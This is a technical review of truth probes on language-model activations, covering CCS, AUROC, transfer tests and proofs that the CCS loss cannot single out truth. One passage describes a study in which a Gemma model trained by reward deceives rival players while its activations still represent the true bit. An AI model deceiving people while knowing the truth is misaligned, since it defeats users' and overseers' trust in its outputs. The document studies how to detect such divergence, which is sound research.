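# Do truth probes generalise? Tests of language models' latent knowledge on ambiguous and unfamiliar questions

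## Truth probes, kinds of ambiguity and tests of generalisation

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build such probes to find out what information a model holds without relying on what it writes. They usually fit a probe on undisputed statements, such as plain facts about cities or animals, and hope to use it later on questions whose answers they do not know. The evidence on whether probes generalise to such questions conflicts, though some of the conflict arises only because people use "ambiguous", "truth" and "generalise" in several senses.

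### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors at each layer are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

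Take the sentence "Paris is in France." Information flows only forwards, so the vector for "Paris" contains nothing about "France", while the vector for the closing full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Most researchers therefore use the vector at the last token. Call it h. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. If "Paris is in France" gives h = (2, −1), then w · h + b is 2 and p is about 0.88. If "Paris is in Japan" gives h = (−1, 1), then w · h + b is −1.5 and p is about 0.18.

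For a supervised probe, people label a few hundred or a few thousand statements, and an optimiser adjusts w and b until p sits near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. The vector w is then the truth direction: moving h along it raises p. (Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, finds such a direction from pairs of opposite answers without any labels.)

A probe's results can depend on which layer and token it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer and found that the truth direction changes with depth, so a result from one layer may not hold a few layers later. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that the word "US" makes the sentence "Boston is in the US." true, and that the model may not carry this signal on to the full stop. They also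 warn against treating p as the model's confidence. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a p of 0.5 may come from a model with weak evidence or from a probe that cannot tell the statements apart.

### Why read activations at all

A language model's answer to a question can differ from the information it has stored. The model first learns to predict human writing, including popular misconceptions, and then learns to produce replies that people rate highly. It may also write falsehoods because it was prompted to or because training rewarded them.

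Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and counted how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear classifier on the activations ranked answers better than any score based on the output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The result shows that a classifier can read correctness from the activations, but this one was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), so it may not work on other subjects.

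In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a system trained to predict text could still track truth, because a system's goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps. They add that the usual ways of eliciting a person's beliefs, such as offering bets, do not carry over to language models, because a model cannot collect winnings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) still relies on behaviour. It starts from the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough, and examines whether one number, the latent belief, is enough to reconstruct a model's responses to many separate questions.

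### Four things "ambiguous" can mean

A sentence's wording may be ambiguous. For example, "Georgia borders Russia" is true of the country but false of the American state. Models' activations do carry some information about this kind of ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish clear questions from ones that lacked a time, a place or other context. Across three models and two datasets, the probes were right between 91% and 97% of the time, and a single neuron often carried most of the signal. But these probes were trained with the labels "clear" and "unclear". A truth probe has no output for ambiguity, so it will still return some value of p for the Georgia sentence.

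An unsettled claim, by contrast, has a plain meaning but no agreed truth value. "Governments should tax inheritances heavily" is a political norm, and adding context will not turn it into a fact. Herrmann and Levinstein give "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as examples of claims that nobody can include in an accuracy test, although these are the sort of claims on which we would like to know a model's view.

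Some claims have a definite truth value that the model cannot know. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, but no amount of reading would tell anyone which. Less extreme cases depend on the training data. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a given model may never have encountered Bissau in training. They group missing entities, contested claims and underspecified sentences together as cases where the model has too little support for either the claim or its negation. This grouping may describe the model's state fairly, but it is too coarse for judging a probe, because the sensible output differs from case to case. For Georgia it depends on the reading, while for the stars it should indicate uncertainty.

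The last sense of ambiguity concerns the experiment rather than the sentence: labels are ambiguous when several concepts fit them equally well. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also what the average speaker thinks and what a user expects to read. A probe trained only on such sentences could have learned any of these properties and would score the same. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs cases in which they differ. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) constructed some in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by opening the prompt with a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement goes against the expectation.

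### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe puts on the right side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. Here are four statements and three imaginary probes.

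| Statement | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ottawa is in Canada (true) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Lima is in Norway (false) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Two true and two false statements make four true–false pairs. Probe A orders three of the pairs correctly, which gives 0.75; its mistake is to score the true statement about Ottawa below the false one that puts Paris in Japan. Probe B orders all four pairs correctly but scores every statement above 0.5, so its accuracy is only 50%. This happens easily when a probe is used on new material and all its scores rise together. Judged by accuracy alone, probe B would look useless, but it only needs a new threshold.

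Probe C ranks every pair backwards, so its AUROC is 0. Flipping its scores would make it a perfect probe, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.5 would stay at chance. The activations contain information that separates true from false, but the probe's scores have the wrong sign.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how ambiguous labels can produce an AUROC near 0. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for always match on ally trials and always differ on rival trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either one. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the called-for answer. A probe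 fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. That probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have picked up only a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Even so, its success shows that an AUROC near 0 does not imply that the model has stopped representing the truth.

### What a test of transfer can change

To test whether a probe transfers, a researcher fits it on one kind of statement and applies it, unchanged, to another. The two kinds can differ in at least five ways. Apart from the penguins, the examples below are of the kind that Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues used.

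| What shifts | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The city of Paris is in France | Penguins can fly |
| Sentence form | The city of Paris is in France | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
| Difficulty | 37 + 15 = 52 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |
| Prompt | The statement alone | The same statement with an instruction to judge its correctness |
| Kind of truth | Water boils at 100°C at sea level | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |

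Many tests change several things at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to the question sets MMLU and TriviaQA. Poulis and colleagues note that the weaker transfer could be due to the wider range of subjects, ambiguity in the questions or the harder task.

A test of generalisation must also leave the probe unchanged. Jayabahu compared 14 variants of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. When he fitted a new probe on ally trials for each variant, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some prompts had inverted the model's representation. When he fitted a single probe on a reference prompt and froze it, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent effect of the prompt had come from refitting.

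### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

Two bodies of research apply truth probes to different kinds of text. In one, the experimenter writes statements such as "Paris is in France", labels each one true or false, and has the model read them. The false statements are made up and often quite silly. In the other, the experimenter asks questions and labels the model's answers correct or incorrect. The false examples are then the model's own mistakes, so a probe may do well by detecting the model's uncertainty, or a type of question that the model often gets wrong.

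Some of the worst results on transfer come from studies of answer correctness. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained error detectors on four models and ten datasets. The detectors worked well within a dataset, especially on the tokens that contain the answer itself. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on the trivia set TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer tokens. The detectors failed to transfer between tasks that require different skills, and the team concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also found that classifiers from different tasks have little in common. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which covers five models and three tasks, the cosine similarity between two tasks' directions (1 for identical,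 0 for unrelated) never exceeded 0.31 and was mostly within 0.17 of zero.

Researchers often cite such findings as evidence against a general truth direction for statements, and Ying and colleagues list both kinds of study together when they describe the dispute. Poulis and colleagues separate the two, which seems right, because a detector of the model's own arithmetic errors may well fail on film trivia even if the model represents the truth of all the sentences it reads in the same way.

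Successful transfer also does not prove that a probe detects correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models whether they believed their own answers, and studied the wrong answers that a model endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14, and the right answers that it rejected. Lu then fitted one direction to correctness and another to the model's self-judgement, and tested how well each transferred between mathematics and questions about films. For every model, and both ways, the self-judgement direction scored above chance and the correctness direction scored below it. Lu kept only confident judgements, on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the study does not show how common these conflicts between judgement and correctness are. Where they do occur, the model's opinion of its answer is what transfers, which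 is another instance of the problem of ambiguous labels.

### When would an internal state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the values read off the activations be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires that the values be logically consistent. If "Paris is in France" gets a high value, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and paraphrasing a statement should not change its value. One can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" should not both get high values. Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the activations work across subjects. Use requires that the model use the representation as it would a belief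 when it produces its output.

The two philosophers hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Too many other properties, such as "most Westerners believe it", match the truth on any set of statements that people can label confidently, and many of these properties are just as coherent.

A transfer test mainly tests uniformity, measured by accuracy on the new material. Accuracy near 0 counts as a failure even though the information is present, because Herrmann and Levinstein treat a direction that flips with the subject matter as a different way of reading the activations. When the new material differs in sentence form, the test also checks coherence, but only partly, because a probe can rank negated statements perfectly among themselves and still give both "Paris is in France" and its negation a p above 0.5. No transfer test can check use. To do that, a researcher has to alter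 the activations along the truth direction and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested large models against all four conditions. They report strong accuracy, moderate coherence, and reliable changes in behaviour when they pushed activations along the probe's direction. They also found directions that were consistent across domains, but they had trained the probes on diverse data. That is an easier test of uniformity than training a probe on cities and testing it on an unrelated topic.

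## Contrast-consistent search and its first transfer tests

Researchers can train a supervised probe only on questions that people can already answer, and the probe may learn what people believe instead of what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems by training a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of two opposite answers to a clear question is right. They reasoned that few other properties of a text would follow this rule, so searching the activations for a direction that follows it should find truth.

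### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a contrast pair. Other opposites also work, such as "positive" and "negative", which Burns and colleagues used for film reviews. The model processes both texts, and its activations at the last token of each give two vectors, h(+) for the text with the first answer and h(−) for the second.

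The two vectors differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one text is true and the other false. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give every pair one high and one low score, and so would satisfy the logical rule perfectly without any information about truth. To remove the effect of the final word, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, then do the same with the "No" vectors. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for the final word (5 or −5) and the second for truth (1 or −1).

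| Text | Activation | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts have a mean of (5, 0) and the "No" texts a mean of (−5, 0), so the subtraction removes the first number and leaves the second unchanged. CCS does not work at all without this step. Burns and colleagues also divide each group by its spread, which puts the two groups on the same scale, but they found this less important.

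The subtraction works here because one question has the answer "Yes" and the other "No". If every answer were "Yes", the "Yes" texts would all be at (5, 1), and subtracting their mean would leave nothing. If nine answers in ten were "Yes", the true "Yes" texts would end up at 0.2 on the truth scale, so close to zero that a little noise could flip them. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets half and half, which requires labels. When the training questions are deliberately unbalanced, the accuracy of CCS falls, more for film reviews than for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The same problem would arise in asking a model whether each of a million payments is fraudulent, since nearly all the answers are "No".

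Subtracting the mean also removes only what all the "Yes" texts have in common. In the review "A great cure for insomnia", the word "great" matches the answer "positive" and clashes with "negative", although "negative" is correct. Whether the answer matches the tone of the words varies from review to review, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove this feature, and it too gives each pair one high and one low value.

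### The loss

The probe has the usual linear form, with weights w and a constant b. From the normalised vectors it computes a probability p(+) for the first text and p(−) for the second. An optimiser starts from random weights and adjusts w and b to reduce the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(+) − (1 − p(−))]² + min(p(+), p(−))²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Both terms are needed, because a probe could make the first term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and the second by giving every text a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues ran the optimiser ten times from different random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss.

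| p(+) | p(−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

When the two probabilities are coherent, meaning they add up to one, the loss is the square of the smaller one, so it is highest for an undecided answer of 0.5 and 0.5. This answer has a higher loss than even 0.4 and 0.4, which is incoherent but has the lowest loss of any pair of equal probabilities.

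Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. But a statement can be true or false without anyone knowing which. A probe that sensibly gave 0.5 to both "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and its opposite would incur a loss of 0.25, while a probe that confidently picked one for some irrelevant reason would incur almost none. CCS thus assumes that every training question has an answer and that the answer is part of the model's latent knowledge. With enough unanswerable questions in the training set, the loss favours any direction that cleanly separates the two statements in each pair, whatever that direction measures.

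The original paper restricts CCS to questions with well-defined answers and leaves those without clear-cut answers to future work, which a later three-way version of CCS takes up. The method also requires that the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when this holds.

### From two probabilities to an answer

After training, CCS averages p(+) and 1 − p(−), which are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". If p(+) is 0.9 and p(−) is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

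The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(+) is larger than p(−). So a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.7 to "No" still answers "Yes", although it has in effect classified both statements as true. The constant b raises or lowers both scores together, so the answer depends only on whether w · (h(+) − h(−)) is positive. CCS can therefore get most answers right even when the probabilities in each pair are inconsistent, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would score a single, unpaired statement.

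The loss doesn't determine whether a high p means "true" or "false". In the table, 0.9 and 0.2 have the same loss as 0.2 and 0.9, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. For each test set, Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy under both interpretations and reported the higher figure. This uses the test labels, though only to choose between two options, and it means that reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. On 400 test questions, coin flips scored this way would average about 52%.

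Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell without labels which of the probe's two groups is the false one. If the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" in different groups, one of them must be false, so the sentence that joins them with "and" is false too. The group the probe assigns that joined sentence to is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues did not test this method, but Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method depends on the probe sorting joined sentences correctly, which is itself a kind of transfer.

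### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering film and product reviews, news topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading questions and everyday physical reasoning. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest, and phrased each task in about nine ways.

Burns and colleagues mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Models often favour one of the two answer words, so they also tested a calibrated version, which shifts the threshold until half the answers fall on each side and is the stronger baseline. They treated a supervised probe on the same activations as a ceiling. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten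 datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot, calibrated (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average gain is 4 points, but T5 gains almost 13, and without T5 the average is just under 2. CCS closes only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the supervised probe. However, it is less sensitive to phrasing than calibrated zero-shot, with a standard deviation of accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

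A further experiment tested whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of absurd questions and answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This prefix had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop in zero-shot accuracy may have come from the odd format rather than from the model imitating falsehoods. CCS was robust on UnifiedQA's encoder, the half of the network that processes the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which produces the output.

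Better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output comes from a test on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. Burns and colleagues moved the answer word to the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the last token had little to do with the question. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the best answers they could extract from the output.

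These models all date from 2022 or earlier, and newer methods have outperformed CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS scored 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (ordinary assistant tasks). The paper's new unsupervised method scored 77%, 90.9% and 68%. Even the CCS figures are on the high side, because they come from the best layer and the better of the two signs.

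### The first transfer tests

A probe trained on one dataset might pick up a quirk of that dataset, such as which answer word tends to be correct. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other. On most datasets, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained and tested on the same data. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% that CCS reached without transfer. They suggested that true and false answers differ most clearly on easy tasks, so easy tasks give a cleaner direction. They concluded from the transfer results as a whole that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task, and that CCS approximately finds this representation.

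The finding is impressive because film reviews have so little in common with physics questions, but the test was easier than it looks. Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each dataset. This left the probe's weights fixed but re-centred its input with the new dataset's own means, which would have corrected any shift that moved all the scores up or down together. They also say they chose the sign for each test set. If they did this for the transfer table too, a probe that ranked the new dataset exactly backwards would have counted as a perfect success, although it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition.

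In all ten datasets, each example is a question with two candidate answers, one of them right, and the probe compares the two. None of the tests in the table uses a statement on its own, a question without an answer, or a subject unknown to the model.

Follow-up experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J partly confirm the transfer result, but only cover datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy. A single CCS probe trained on all these datasets together is about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS cannot just be finding an unrelated shortcut for each dataset.

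The same experiments include a control that the original paper lacked, a probe with random weights and no training. Because the better of the two signs counts, such a probe must score at least 50%, but on some of the easier datasets it averages about 75%, compared with about 95% for CCS. A score that far above 50% means that a random direction in these activations carries some information about the right answer. Comparing CCS with a random probe therefore measures the effect of training better than comparing it with 50%.

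CCS can also find more than one good direction. After training one probe, one can train a second whose direction must be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Accuracy declines only slightly over twenty rounds. For UnifiedQA, it falls from 92% to 91% in the first step.

The model probably doesn't have twenty different notions of truth. If the true and false groups lie far apart in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, their centres will differ a little along many directions, and each of these can separate the groups. The twenty probes might then give nearly the same answers. Consistent with this, removing just the direction from the mean of the false texts to the mean of the true ones reduces the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Geometry partly explains this drop, since two groups with the same mean are usually hard to separate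 with any linear probe.

The many directions still matter for generalisation, because probes that agree on film reviews and news topics may disagree on a contested or unanswerable question. The loss then gives no reason to trust one probe over another.

The follow-up also found that trained CCS probes are often logically inconsistent on new questions. A probe will call both members of a pair true, or both false, and get the answer right only because it gives the true one a higher score. Its loss is sometimes above 0.20, which is what it would get by answering 0.4 to everything. For GPT-J, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer can sharply reduce the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, though not that of a supervised probe. CCS is more robust to such remarks when applied eight layers earlier.

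### How much work the loss does

The CCS loss, which is built on the rule that opposite answers must have opposite truth values, adds little accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the same contrast pairs. One takes the difference h(+) − h(−) for each pair and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. Their average accuracies were 69.2% and 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Measured from the 50% floor, they achieved 91% and 93% of the improvement that CCS did. Nearly all of CCS's performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs and the normalisation. The exception was T0, the model left out of the averages, where principal component analysis reached only 58.9% and CCS reached 77.6%.

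This is less of a coincidence than it seems. CCS decides by the difference between the two vectors, and principal component analysis works on the same differences. EleutherAI, an open research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, also showed that the two methods look for similar things. Write s(+) and s(−) for a pair's scores along some direction, before the sigmoid. Principal component analysis picks the direction with the largest average of

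[s(+) − s(−)]² = s(+)² + s(−)² − 2 · s(+) · s(−).

The first two terms on the right correspond to confidence because they are large when the scores are far from zero. The last term corresponds to consistency because it adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs. Scores of 2 and −2 give 16, scores of 2 and 2 give 0, and scores of 0.1 and −0.1 give 0.04.

EleutherAI wanted a more robust method because the results of CCS varied so much between runs, datasets and models. The team gave the consistency and confidence terms adjustable weights and added two more terms, one that rewards equal scores for paraphrases and one that uses labels where they exist. They tested the method on models that answer truthfully or wrongly depending on a name in the prompt, training probes on easy questions in the truthful setting and testing them on hard questions in the untruthful one. Averaged over all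 layers, the best combinations of terms had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for labels alone and 0.611 for the original principal component method. The team called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The best combinations all included the confidence term and left out the consistency term, which made results worse on average. This gives little support to the idea that logical consistency makes a probe transfer, though the result may not hold elsewhere, because the probes were reading activations at a position that these models' training had not covered.

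### The eigenproblem version

The original explanation for CCS's confidence term is that without it the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this on Llama-2-7b by training probes with one term at a time, from 30 random starts. With only the confidence term, accuracy stayed high, at 98% on statements about which country a city is in and 81% on film reviews. With only the consistency term, it fell to 70% and 60%. Blocking the two ways in which a linear probe can end up answering 0.5 to every training text did not restore accuracy, so the confidence term must improve accuracy in some other way.

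What it does is steer the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to one and the consistency term is satisfied for no interesting reason. Consistency is only informative in relation to the size of the scores. Compare two directions:

- Along the first, a pair scores 0.01 and 0.01. The sum is 0.02, which is tiny, but the two scores are identical.
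- Along the second, a pair scores 3 and −2.8. The sum is 0.2, ten times larger, but the scores are nearly opposite.

The consistency term alone is lower for the first direction, though only the second separates the two answers. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose to minimise a ratio, with both sums running over all the pairs:

λ = Σ [s(+) + s(−)]² / Σ [s(+)² + s(−)²]

It is 0 when the scores are exact opposites, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are equal. It is 2 for the first direction above and about 0.002 for the second. Fry and colleagues had already tried a related loss, built from the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its members, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). At one setting it gave weights very similar to those of CCS, and at another it gave tentatively better accuracy.

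Minimising such a ratio is a standard problem in linear algebra. Put the sums h(+) + h(−) in the rows of a matrix C, and all the activations in the rows of a matrix X. The directions w to look for are the solutions of

CᵀC w = λ XᵀX w,

which are called eigenvectors, and the number λ that belongs to each, its eigenvalue, is the ratio above. A computer finds them all at once, without a random start. Schouten and Bloem also tried a version that subtracts the denominator from the numerator instead of dividing by it. What remains is twice the sum of s(+) · s(−), so this version amounts to principal component analysis on the differences with the first two terms taken out.

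The table compares these methods on six of their tests. The CCS column gives the lowest, median and highest accuracy over the 30 starts.

| Dataset and token | CCS (%) | Principal component (%) | Eigenproblem, difference (%) | Eigenproblem, ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
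| SNLI (entailment), answer word | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (cause and effect), answer word | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE (entailment), answer word | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The first two rows qualify the earlier finding about principal component analysis. It matches CCS on both datasets at the answer word but drops to chance at the full stop. The second principal component still classifies the cities at 97% and the reviews at 92% there, so the information is present, but some other feature varies more at that position. The eigenproblem versions avoid this problem because a direction must contrast the two answers to rank highly, however much the activations vary along it.

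The eigenproblem matches CCS's accuracy on datasets where CCS is reliable, and gives a single result between CCS's best and worst runs on datasets where its accuracy varies by chance. Hard datasets remain hard, and on SNLI both versions of the eigenproblem are less accurate than the median CCS run.

The eigenvalues are more useful for diagnosis. In the difference version, a strong contrast between the two answers produces a large eigenvalue. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, so the pairs differ in one main respect. The eigenvalues are more even on the datasets where CCS is erratic. COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, has two that stand out.

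Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores along COPA's first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. In one item, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the two possible results are "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry". These answers differ in sentiment as well as plausibility, and the model's activations reflect the difference in sentiment more strongly. The second direction picked the plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. So at least some of the failure on COPA comes from using pairs that contrast two things at once, rather than from a lack of knowledge in the model.

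However, Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples or check the labels to identify either direction. The eigenvalues indicate how many contrasts the pairs contain, but not which one is truth. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so it doesn't show which end is "true" and which is "false". Minimising the original loss has the same weakness, and a later proof shows that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy that loss.

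The new version also does not show whether the model uses the direction the method finds. When truth is correlated with some other feature, the direction that best separates true from false texts differs from the one along which a researcher would have to push the activations to make the model treat a true text as false. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find each direction separately, but both of their formulations force the two to be the same.

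## When a character's opinion competes with the truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately made other features compete with the right answer, as sentiment had done by accident on COPA. They first proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth, then added random words and invented opinions to the prompts to see what CCS would find instead.

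### Why the loss cannot single out truth

The first theorem concerns any feature h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, even one as trivial as whether the question begins with "Is". A probe can give the "Yes" text the probability p(+) = h and the "No" text the probability p(−) = 1 − h. According to the theorem, this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its answer to every question is h.

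| Question | Correct answer | h (begins with "Is"?) | p(+) | p(−) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The proof only requires substituting h into the two terms of the loss. The consistency term is the square of h − (1 − (1 − h)), which is h − h = 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, one of which is always 0. The loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, since both terms are squares. The probe's answer is the average of p(+) and 1 − p(−), which is (h + h)/2 = h.

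This probe gets only one of the three questions right, but its loss is zero, as it would be for a probe that gave any of the eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers. The loss scores each question's pair separately, so it can't favour the correct set of answers over the other seven.

The first theorem describes probes that output exactly 0 or 1, which a sigmoid never does. The second covers probes with any outputs. A trained probe can be made to give any chosen list of answers by subtracting both of its probabilities from 1 wherever its answer differs from the list. If p(+) is 0.9 and p(−) is 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The consistency term is 0.01 both before and after.

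The original confidence term does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the term with the square of the smallest of p(+), p(−), 1 − p(+) and 1 − p(−), which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, one can change any probe's answers to any others without changing its loss. All their experiments use the corrected loss.

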